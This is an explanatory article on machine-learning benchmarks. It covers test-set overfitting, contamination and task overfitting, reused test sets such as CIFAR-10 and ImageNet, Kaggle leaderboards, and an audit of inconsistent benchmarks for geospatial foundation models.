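# Choosing shared evaluation tasks for machine-learning methods: comparability and benchmark overfitting

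## Why shared tasks help comparison and invite overfitting

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn skills, such as reading handwriting or translating text, from examples instead of hand-written rules. Much of its research goes into methods, such as network architectures, training algorithms and recipes for preparing data. Theory seldom settles which of two methods works better, so researchers run both on a task and compare the scores. A benchmark is a fixed task, with its data and scoring rule, that many groups use to make these comparisons. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant way of evaluating models and as the field's "iron rule", meaning that researchers accept a new algorithm largely because it beats the best earlier score.

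Benchmarks let readers compare scores from different papers because the task and test conditions match. They also give everyone the same target, and a method can come to fit its peculiarities. Researchers who each pick their own task face less of this risk, but readers can't compare their results.

### Training data, test data and methods

The basic safeguard in machine learning is to split the data into a training set, used to fit the model, and a test set of examples not used in training, used to score it. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course page, explains that a machine-learning system is meant to handle unseen inputs, and that anyone who knew all the inputs in advance could use a lookup table instead.

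Two portions are rarely enough, because developers usually train more than once. They try one learning rate, look at the score, and try another. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training starts. If they use the test set to guide such choices, it becomes part of the training. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises making these choices on a third portion, the validation set, and using the test set once, at the end.

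Evaluating a method is different from evaluating a model, because a method is a training procedure that can produce many models. Lones uses ten-fold cross-validation to show the difference. A researcher splits the data into ten parts and trains ten models, each time leaving out a different part for testing. Together, the ten scores are good evidence about the method, but the model with the highest score may simply have been tested on the easiest part, so that score is poor evidence about that model.

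A method's score also depends on the evaluation protocol, which consists of the data split, the number of runs, the metric, and the effort spent tuning hyperparameters. Scores from two papers that use the same dataset but different protocols may not be comparable.

### How shared tasks became the norm

Evaluation of this kind was not yet standard in the late 1970s, as Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. An AI boom at that time soon collapsed, and by the mid-1980s American funders distrusted the field. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, restarted funding for speech recognition by building the programme around measurement. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to create shared speech data and judged success by performance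 on that data. Kenneth Church called the resulting projects "glamour-and-deceit-proof". The abstract of a 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science also traces the arrangement to a wish to guard against fraud.

Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) describe how a "common task" worked. The organisers first published a detailed evaluation plan drawn up with the researchers. NIST wrote and maintained the scoring software. Participants received training and development data at the start, while the organisers withheld the evaluation data for periodic public tests. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, with someone telling them what to do and then testing them over and over. According to Church, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They had discovered hill climbing,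 which means repeatedly making a small change and keeping it if the score rises. Much of the field's progress came from this habit, but it is also the source of the worry about overfitting.

Shared tasks also spread outside the DARPA programmes, in a looser form. In 1987 David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put online a collection of datasets that became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers took it up quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings. Unlike NIST, the repository withheld no data, so anyone who downloaded a dataset could test on it as often as they liked.

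### The trade-off

Suppose method A beats its baseline, the existing method it is compared with, by 3 points on dataset X, and method B beats its own baseline by 5 points on dataset Y. These results don't show which method is better, because Y may leave more room for improvement or B's inventors may have chosen a weak baseline. Now suppose someone runs both methods on X, and A scores 2 points higher. The scores are now directly comparable, but suppose also that A's inventors spent two years on X and tried several hundred settings there, while B was run with the settings that suited Y. A's lead may then come from the extra tuning rather than from a better method.

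Papers on the same problem often test their methods on different datasets, which makes their results hard to compare. *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for AutoML, software that chooses and tunes machine-learning models automatically. It points to three AutoML papers that appeared at about the same time but used different selections of datasets, so their results could not be compared directly. The problem can be much larger, as in geospatial foundation models, where an audit of 152 papers counted 401 benchmarks. Researchers who choose their own datasets can also cherry-pick those that favor their method. Even papers that name the same dataset may have used different data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers used the Iris dataset, measurements of 150 flowers, for years before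 anyone noticed that several versions with different values were in circulation. The published accuracies on Iris are therefore not necessarily comparable.

The second half is harder to see from outside, because the usual rules don't limit what happens before the test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes, in presenting the book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, that "anything goes on the training set." Evidence comes from studies that retested methods with the same network architecture and tuning budget. Liao, Taori and colleagues, whose *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021) reviews 107 survey papers on evaluation, cite several in metric learning, where a model learns to place similar items close together. In these studies the best methods differed only marginally, and most of the apparent progress had come from newer networks and more tuning.

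*Datasets* rejects the idea that machine-learning laboratories should each collect their own sample by a published procedure, as laboratories in other sciences do, instead of sharing a test set. Even very careful attempts to recreate a test set have shifted the scores by more than the differences researchers want to measure, although the ranking of methods often stays the same. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, writes that without benchmarks there are only "rhetorical argument and incomparable anecdotes", but that with them researchers have very few safeguards against overfitting as a whole field.

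### Three faults that need different remedies

"Overfitting to the benchmark" covers several faults, and fixing one may not help with another. Liao and colleagues usefully distinguish internal validity, meaning whether a reported gain is real on the benchmark itself, from external validity, meaning what that gain implies for other datasets of the same kind and eventually for practical use.

Test-set overfitting is a failure of internal validity. It arises when researchers make repeated choices on one test sample, and it disappears on a fresh sample from the same source. If 100 methods each have a true accuracy of exactly 90%, their measured scores on a test set of 1,000 examples will vary by chance around 90%, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the methods err independently, the best of them will score about 92.4%, and its lead will vanish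 on new examples. This can happen without anyone cheating, and Lones points out that a whole community can overfit in this way even if every member uses the test set only once.

Organizers can counter this overfitting by drawing a fresh test sample or by limiting what developers learn from the old one. The film-rental company Netflix limited what developers learned in its prize competition of 2006 to 2009. It kept about three million ratings secret, using half for the leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt later devised the Ladder, a leaderboard rule that publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by some margin and otherwise repeats the old one. They proved that the best score on such a leaderboard stays accurate.

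Task overfitting is a problem of external validity. The gain on the benchmark is real, but it depends on some feature of that dataset and does not carry over to other tasks of the same kind. A fresh sample from the same source would show the same gain, so only a different task can expose the problem. Liao and colleagues give a medical example. Classifiers scored well at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays by spotting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. More X-rays from the same collection would have contained more chest drains, so the classifiers would have scored well on those too. When investigators filtered out the images with chest drains, performance fell by over 20% on clinically relevant subsets. Task overfitting can also affect the choice between methods. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, the best-known image-classification benchmark, were not likely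 to do better on the chest X-ray benchmark CheXpert.

Contamination means that test examples, or close copies of them, are in the training data. It is also a failure of internal validity, but it can happen before anyone has tested the model. In CIFAR-100, a popular collection of small images, 10% of the test images have duplicates in the training set, and removing them lowers model performance by up to 14% in relative terms. Researchers can fix contamination by removing the overlap or testing on examples that the model cannot have seen. Adding more public benchmarks does not help if the training data include those too.

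The review by Liao and colleagues gives partial evidence of how common each fault is. Test-set overfitting, the danger textbooks would lead one to expect, was slight or absent on several famous benchmarks and in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, though most of this evidence concerns classification. Weak baselines and loose protocols did far more visible damage. In recommender systems, well-tuned matrix factorisation, an old technique, outperformed all the newer methods in the comparison. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the best of three implementations of the same algorithm reached a reward of nearly 2,000 on a simulated running task, compared with 500 for another. In machine translation, unstated parameters can change the standard BLEU score by up to 1.8 points, while only 0.14 points separated the two leading systems on one dataset.

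Because the review collects papers that examine evaluation practice, it shows that the same failures recur across fields, but not what share of all papers have them. In its own small survey of 103 randomly sampled benchmarking papers from four large conferences, the average paper used 4.1 datasets, and more than 65% used three or fewer. Results on so few datasets are weak evidence of external validity, that is, that a method works in general.

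### Public or private tasks

Testing on data that developers have never seen could address all three faults, but Gijsbers and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Good public datasets are scarce, so AutoML developers use the same ones to improve their systems and to report results, and nobody can treat those datasets as truly unseen. Collecting new ones would take a prohibitive effort, and developers could start tuning to them as soon as they were published. If the organisers keep the data private, independent researchers can't fully reproduce the benchmark.

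Gijsbers and colleagues encountered a severe form of this problem in their own comparison. Some AutoML systems use information learned from earlier datasets to speed up their search. One of them, Auto-sklearn 2, had learned from hundreds of datasets, many of them also in the benchmark, and there was no practical way to remove individual datasets. The researchers judged its results likely to be too optimistic and left it out of their main ranking.

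Groups that have faced this dilemma have repeatedly turned to four remedies. One is to evaluate each method on a diverse suite of tasks, in the hope that no method can fit the quirks of all of them. Gijsbers and colleagues used 71 classification and 33 regression tasks from varied domains. They hope that the size of the suite makes overfitting less of a problem, but concede that this is difficult to guarantee.

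Another is the held-out task, which organisers keep from developers until the methods are finished. In a series of AutoML competitions, entrants submitted code and improved it against a public leaderboard, but could not change it once the organisers began running it on new datasets. Some of these datasets came from public repositories, and the organisers reformatted them to hide their origin. Most methods failed to return a result on at least some datasets, often for mundane reasons such as running out of memory.

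A compromise is to require a small shared core of tasks in every paper and let researchers add others that suit their own claims. Speech researchers tried this early, because by 1993 they were working on accents, noise, unfamiliar microphones and other problems that a single compulsory test could not cover. Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues describe the solution in *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation* (1994). Every site had to take a central test, the Hub, and could choose among nine optional ones, the Spokes. For one compulsory run in the Hub, every site had to use the same training speech and the same language model (the component that estimates which words are likely to follow which), so that differences in score would reflect how well each system modelled sound. Eleven groups took part. The drawback of making the Spokes optional was that some could go unused. No site attempted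 the one that tested whether systems tuned to the *Wall Street Journal* could cope with articles from another newspaper.

The last remedy is to record every deliberate variation from the standard set-up, so that readers can tell what produced a change in score. In the Spokes, a site that tested a technique for coping with unfamiliar microphones had to run its system again on the same recordings with the technique switched off. The difference between the two runs measured the technique's effect. Kubala and colleagues warned against comparing systems from different sites, because two sites on the same Spoke might be using quite different language models.

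## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: one test set reused for a decade

The image-classification benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show what happens when a whole field tests on the same data for years. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 of the pictures set aside for testing. The most widely used version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its organisers never released the labels of its 100,000 test images, so researchers use the 50,000 public validation images as the test set, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

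All groups used the same images, labels and train-test split, but each chose its own architecture, training recipe and amount of tuning, and nobody limited how often a group could check its test score. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. For each paper, researchers ran many more tests than they published.

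### What theory predicts

The easy case is the one in which researchers fix k models before anyone scores them on the n test examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for it. The probability that at least one of the k measured accuracies is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent results can stray from its true value. Applying it to each model and adding up the k probabilities gives the total. Setting that total equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives

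ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 test examples and a 5% risk, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Because the margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, a test set of this size could serve a very large number of them.

Researchers, though, choose each new model after seeing earlier scores, so the bound no longer holds. An extreme example shows how far off the scores can then be. Suppose a researcher submits 1,000 lists of coin-flip answers to a two-class test with 10,000 items. Each list scores close to 50%. The researcher reverses all the answers in any list that scores below half, which raises the average to about 50.4%, and then combines the lists by majority vote on each item. Each list is now right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The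 right answer leads by about 8 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so it wins on about 60% of items. On fresh data, the same vote with the same reversals scores about 50%, because the answers are still random.

The error here is 10 points, whereas the bound for fixed models would have allowed 2.3. It also grows much faster, roughly as √(k/n) instead of √(ln k / n), so 10,000 guessers would reach about 79%. Blum and Hardt's own version drops the losing lists instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% in this example. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for a simulated leaderboard. The combined submission scored much better than chance on the leaderboard and at chance on the other 8,000 labels.

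Nobody builds image classifiers this way. But if researchers used test scores as efficiently as the guesser does, a benchmark used in thousands of papers would have had more than enough test runs for severe overfitting.

### New test sets made by the old recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for such damage by repeating the steps that had produced the original test sets. For CIFAR-10, they drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the images, following the same instructions as the original labellers. The new test set contained 2,000 images.

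For ImageNet, the team collected photographs uploaded to the image-hosting site Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, saw grids of 48 candidates and picked the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The team also mixed some original ImageNet images into the grids, so it knew how often workers picked those. It then chose 10,000 new images with pick rates distributed similarly to the originals' within each class, and removed any mistakes by hand.

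Every model tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a version of VGG, an older and widely used network, fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its drop in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses, was equivalent to about five years of progress.

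The models' ranking hardly changed on the new test sets. On ImageNet, the first-placed model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but their new accuracies were the same to one decimal place. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, stayed 64th. New accuracy rose almost linearly with old accuracy. Each additional percentage point on the old sets came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

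### Harder images or overfitting

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts: chance in drawing the new sample, overfitting to the old test set, and a real difference between the old and new images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point either way. One model's drop isn't enough to separate the other two causes, but comparing models gives some guidance. Later models came out of more years of tuning on the same test data, so they should have lost the most if overfitting had caused the drops, but they lost the least.

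This is good evidence against severe overfitting but weaker evidence against mild overfitting. When a test becomes harder, strong models usually lose fewer points than weak ones because they make fewer errors in the first place. That effect could mask a little extra overfitting among the newest models. Recht and colleagues also say they could not rule out that reuse of the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking just as stable.

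They also have direct evidence that the choice of images matters. They assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, changing only how often workers had to have picked an image for it to be included. In the set matched to the original, the average pick rate was 73%, and the models' accuracy averaged 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they required a rate of at least 70% for every image, the average rate rose to 85% and the drop shrank to 3.2 points. With the ten most-picked images per class, the average rate was 93% and the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. The labels were correct in all three sets, yet changing the selection rule moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of the later networks in the comparison.

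So harder images can produce a drop of this size, but the experiment doesn't quite show that they caused this one. The original images had an average pick rate of 71%, so by that measure the matched set was slightly easier, and the researchers could not say what made its images harder for the models. Their best guess was small differences in how people labelled the images. Settling the question would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first and then left unused for years. The researchers knew of no such set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

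### Competitions with a second test set

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has many such test sets. Participants receive the test inputs without labels and submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle scores every submission on a public and a private portion of the data but shows only the public score until the deadline. The private score decides the winner. Since Kaggle normally divides the data at random, a systematic difference between the two scores points to overfitting rather than to harder examples in one portion.

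Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that were scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference was within two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five had larger gaps, and the researchers found a defect in the data for each. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random, and another drew its 4,000 or so test examples from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples.

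Overfitting should be worst among the top submissions, so the researchers examined the best 10% separately. Public scores in this group were about one point too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases, but too low in a speech-recognition contest. In most of the biggest contests, a more sensitive statistical test found more large gaps than random splitting would produce. The top submissions departed furthest from chance and each team's first submission the least, as expected if teams were slowly fitting the public data. Some overfitting therefore probably occurred, but it rarely exceeded one point. Based on the competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

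The study compared scores and did not examine changes in rank. When hundreds of teams have almost the same score, chance alone will reorder them between the public and private leaderboards, so a large change in rank would not have indicated overfitting. Kaggle also limits how often a team may submit, which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet never did. Even so, the largest of the 34 accuracy contests received 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores agreed closely, including among the highest scores.

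### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation starts from the Ladder, a leaderboard rule under which a new score appears only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Blum and Hardt prove their bound by counting what a participant can learn from the leaderboard. If the margin is one percentage point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. Every other submission gets the same reply. This limits the number of paths a series of submissions can take, so the bound for models fixed in advance can be applied to all the models on all those paths at once. With a suitable margin, the error of the leaderboard's best score is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which again depends on k only through a logarithm.

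In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce for that many random guesses. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't make rankings worse.

Neither CIFAR-10 nor ImageNet was run under the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers behave as if they had been. A group that checks only whether its new model clearly beats the best one so far, and otherwise ignores the result, extracts very little information from the test set. The majority vote succeeds because the guesser sorts the lists by tiny differences in score that such a group would ignore.

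It is unclear how closely researchers keep to this habit, since many of them surely learn something from their failures. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard (2015)* finds that the protection weakens when one participant has many accounts, and that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Thousands of groups that read one another's papers are somewhat like one participant with many accounts. The argument also weakens when researchers judge models by many criteria, because a new model then has many ways to count as an improvement.

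The second explanation is that the models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same image, for all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. The average was 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

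Reusing a test set carries less risk of overfitting when the models are similar. The standard bound adds up the k models' probabilities of a misleading score, ignoring any overlap between them. But if two models are right and wrong on almost the same images, a sample that overstates one model's accuracy will overstate the other's too, so the second model adds little to the risk. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models could be tested on the ImageNet validation set with every accuracy correct to within one point, at 95% confidence. The standard bound guarantees this for about 257,000 models. Accounting for the similarity between pairs of models raises the figure about fourfold. The figure rises to 100 million if every model also classifies one group of easy images correctly and the models err independently on the rest. Real models don't quite fit that assumption, but the researchers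 think the mismatch makes their figure too low.

These figures apply to models fixed in advance. For models chosen based on earlier scores, the paper's guarantee improves only if the possible models are similar enough, which is hard to verify for a whole field. The team did find that networks an automatic search program had chosen step by step on CIFAR-10 were highly similar, agreeing on about 97.5% of images.

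Shared luck also helps explain why rankings hold up better than scores. An unusually easy or hard test sample moves two models' scores in the same direction and mostly preserves the difference between them. Suppose two models have the same true accuracy and are tested on 10,000 images. If they agree on 62% of the images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.62 points. If they agree on 85%, the standard deviation falls to 0.39 points.

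Recht and colleagues considered two explanations for their results, the Ladder and a limited range of models, and found little evidence to favour one over the other. The two are compatible, so both may have contributed.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

The rebuilt test sets and the Kaggle scores reflect the combined result of many people's decisions, so they don't isolate the effect of any single one. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) isolated one by deliberately breaking the textbook rule against choosing hyperparameters on test data and measuring how much they gained. The practice is not rare. They cite, among others, the developers of the language model RoBERTa, who kept the version that scored best on one set of data and reported that same score.

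The experiment compares two ways of choosing from the same trained models. In each run, the researchers randomly split the data into new training, validation and test sets. They trained 30 models, each with a random combination of hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, and scored every model on both the validation and test sets. The approved method picks the model with the highest validation score, while the forbidden method picks the one with the highest test score. The gap is the test accuracy of the forbidden method's pick minus that of the approved method's pick. It cannot be negative, because the forbidden method always picks the model with the highest test score.

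They did this 30 times for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, a small artificial task called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from the GLUE suite. In one of these, MRPC, the model must decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Benchmark | Runs with no gap | Mean gap for each architecture (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Effect on ranking |
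|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 41.2% | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | none |
| MRPC | 12.9% | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | one neighbouring pair swapped |

On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set gained nothing in almost half the runs. In 98.3% of those runs, both methods chose the same settings, and in the rest, different settings tied. When one combination is clearly the best, it tends to score highest on any reasonable sample. The language tasks have less data and noisier training, so the two methods agreed less often there and the gap was larger.

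The researchers compared the average gap with how much a network's score ordinarily varied when they repeated the whole procedure with new data splits and seeds. In 20 of the 24 combinations in the table, the gap was smaller than one standard deviation. The four exceptions were all on MRPC, where the gap reached 1.13 standard deviations. They also report that the effect is statistically significant everywhere, but this adds little. Since the gap is never negative and ties count as half a win, test tuning cannot score below 50% on their measure, and a modest number of runs with any gap at all will make the result significant.

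The gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared on new data, which fits the definition of test-set overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues ran the chosen models on the 2,000 new images that Recht's team had collected, and the difference between the two methods was within the noise.

The rankings were nearly the same under both methods. They were identical on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and one of the language tasks, and on each of the other two, two neighbouring models swapped places. On MRPC, those models had been only 0.30 points apart, far less than the variation between runs. The top model was the same on every benchmark.

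This stability depends on treating all the models alike. In the paper's averages for MRPC, the language model DeBERTa came first with 86.23% when tuned on validation data, ahead of RoBERTa with 85.96%. If only RoBERTa had been tuned on the test data, its reported score would have been 87.13%, enough for first place. On CIFAR-10, tuning only VGG on the test data would have put it at 93.71%, above a ResNet with 93.61%. Readers seldom know which data each paper's models were tuned on, so the stability is more reassuring about a benchmark where everyone tunes on the test data than about a comparison between two papers.

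The search was also mild. It used thirty random trials, far fewer than a large laboratory can run, and random search doesn't use one test score to decide what to try next, as a person or an optimisation program would. A repeat with 100 trials and larger data splits, for one network on MNIST-1D, found no gap in 53% of runs, close to the 57% in the main experiment. But the repeat still used random search, and no single search represents the combined choices of thousands of groups over ten years. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report test-set tuning openly. Their data support open reporting better than they support the tuning itself, since anyone can avoid the gap by setting aside a validation set.

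### Do rankings carry over to other datasets?

So far the evidence concerns new samples of the same task, which cannot reveal task overfitting.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images, but differs from it in most other respects. They chose classes that are not in ImageNet and took the images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. They selected images by comparing each caption with the dictionary definition of the class. No person checked the labels, and many are wrong. The best network reached about 50% accuracy on ImageNot, compared with about 85% on ImageNet.

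They then trained six architectures from scratch, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). The six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on AlexNet by about the same relative amount as it had there. Researchers who know the expected order might keep adjusting an underperforming network until it fits that order, so the pair set rules beforehand. They tuned only the learning rate, its schedule and one other setting, searched the same values for every network, and gave each the same number of training runs. They would widen the search only if a network failed to train at all.

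If the field had competed on ImageNot during the 2010s, it would probably have recognised the same six architectures as advances. However, the comparison is coarse, because these are landmark designs from a whole decade and most papers claim much smaller improvements. When the researchers trained the same networks on CIFAR-10, the top two changed places, although the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison is also limited because ImageNot's pictures come from the web, as ImageNet's do.

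In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes. The tasks were to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, grade eye disease from retinal scans, locate proteins in microscope images, detect skin cancer, diagnose disease in cassava leaves and classify land use from satellite pictures. The team took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with accuracies there from 57% to 83%, and trained each further on every task with extensive tuning.

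Across the full range of ImageNet accuracy, networks that scored higher on ImageNet generally did better on the other tasks. Among those above 70%, the relation nearly vanished on four of the six tasks. In that group, ten more points on ImageNet went with about half a point more on skin cancer, 0.2 on cassava leaves, 0.1 on eye disease and none on satellite pictures, with each metric on a scale of 0 to 100. The same difference went with 1.1 more points on animal photographs and 2.9 on protein images, but the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.26, so a network's ImageNet rank was a poor guide to its rank even on those two tasks.

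A flat line can also mean that a task has no room left for improvement. This probably explains the satellite pictures, on which most networks scored above 99%. It doesn't explain the retinal scans, where the researchers raised scores by about 3 points on a 100-point scale by adding training data, using larger images and varying the training pictures more. The winner of the original Kaggle contest did better still. With the researchers' changes, the 50-layer version of a standard network scored 89.6 and the 152-layer version, which is better on ImageNet, scored 89.0. On cassava leaves, the winner of the cassava contest got 89.4% from MobileNet, a small network, and 88.8% from a much newer design.

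An earlier study, which Kornblith worked on, had found that better ImageNet networks were consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues traced all 12 to images from the web. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 part with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation, so their procedure probably does not explain the different results. They conjecture that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance well on web images and less well on others. In a further analysis that fits this conjecture, a network's average accuracy on the other practical tasks helped predict its result on five of the six, even after they accounted for ImageNet accuracy. Six datasets cannot establish a general rule, and the largest gains were on the protein images, which look nothing like ImageNet. But their study shows that a ranking can hold on new ImageNet images and still be of little help in choosing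 a network for retinal scans.

### Rankings as the product of benchmarks

In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks", because they replicate far better than accuracies do. Salaudeen and Hardt support this with a thought experiment in which two copies of a benchmark each have a different share of their labels replaced with random ones. Both copies measure the same ability, but every model's accuracy would differ between them. Judged by accuracy, the results would seem not to replicate, even though the models' ranking would be the same on both copies.

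The thesis fits the rebuilt test sets, the test-tuning experiment and ImageNot. Hardt also writes that models that do better on ImageNet do better elsewhere, which is too broad given the results on eye disease and cassava leaves. The ranking of models is dependable on a new sample of the same task, except for near ties. It is a reasonable first guess for a different task, but a weaker one when the images do not come from the web.

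Hardt also names the condition that competing models learn from the same training data, which researchers in the ImageNet era met with almost no effort. Language-model developers instead train on different and often undisclosed collections of web text, so a model trained on more material resembling the test can outrank a better one.

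## Geospatial foundation models: 152 papers and 401 benchmarks

Researchers who build geospatial foundation models have hundreds of benchmarks, and most papers share few of them, whereas image classification had a few that almost everyone used. A geospatial foundation model is a neural network that learns from large numbers of satellite or aerial images and then serves as a starting point for many mapping tasks, such as tracking floods or telling crops apart. Labelled satellite images are scarce, so developers first train the network on unlabelled ones (pretraining), often by hiding parts of each image and making the network fill them in. Users then adapt the network to their own task with a much smaller set of labelled images.

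Researchers test a model by adapting it to several labelled datasets. To save compute, they can leave the pretrained part, called the encoder, unchanged and train only a small component on top of it. For maps, where the model must label every pixel, this component is called a decoder. The score then depends on the decoder and on how the researchers prepared the images, as well as on the encoder they want to test.

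*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audits 152 papers on these models. Language models extracted the benchmarks, scores and test conditions in two independent passes, and one of the researchers checked every case where the passes disagreed. Five people then reviewed a random sample of 37 papers. A majority endorsed the extracted list of benchmarks for all 37 papers, but endorsed the sampled score in only 30 of 35 cases. Most disputes about scores concerned the test conditions, not the number itself. The audit's count of benchmarks is more reliable than its count of conflicting scores, because identifying conflicts depends on matching those conditions correctly.

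### Few benchmarks in common

The papers contain 1,046 evaluations on 401 different benchmarks. Each paper has about seven on average, so researchers test on enough datasets, but they often choose different ones. The three most popular benchmarks account for only 10.6% of the evaluations, and 50 of the 143 papers with usable data (35%) use none of the ten most popular. Even the other 93 may not be comparable with one another, since two papers can each use a top-ten benchmark without using the same one.

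Among papers from major conferences and journals, 29% used none of the ten most popular benchmarks, so obscure papers don't explain the lack of common tests. Corley and colleagues also found no improvement since 2023, which counts against the hope that a young field will settle on common tests by itself. A survey in *PANGAEA* (2024), which presents a collection of geospatial benchmarks, had already shown that every model came with its own protocol and tasks. Researchers had barely tested some abilities, including detecting changes between two dates.

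Such variety might protect the field from overfitting to any one dataset. The audit shows the drawbacks of this variety but did not measure overfitting, so it can't confirm the benefit.

### Different scores on the same benchmark

Corley and colleagues also checked whether papers report similar scores when they use the same benchmark. They grouped results that matched on model, benchmark, metric, adaptation method and share of the training data used. There were 252 groups with scores from at least two papers. The median gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.1 points, but 47 groups had a gap of at least 5 points and 18 had a gap of at least 10.

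The median may be low partly because researchers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers, and a copied score matches its source exactly. Unless papers state which scores they copied, readers can't tell how often independent runs agree. The table gives four of the ten largest gaps.

| Model | Benchmark and metric | Lowest score | Highest score | What the papers leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
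| GPT-4o | UC Merced, accuracy | 43.5 | 88.8 | prompts, model version and choice of images |
| CROMA | m-Cashew-Plantation, mean IoU | 30.1 | 62.2 | details of the decoder |
| Scale-MAE | RESISC45, accuracy | 78.0 | 95.7 | whether the encoder stayed frozen |
| ResNet-50 | OSCD, recall | 25.1 | 38.9 | which network produced the lower score |

In the last case, a paper attributes its score to ResNet-50, but the number matches an earlier experiment with ResNet-18, a smaller network.

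The model CROMA learns from radar and optical images together. On m-Cashew-Plantation, it has to map cashew plantations in satellite images. The metric is mean intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the model's map and the correct map assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Mean IoU is the average over the classes.

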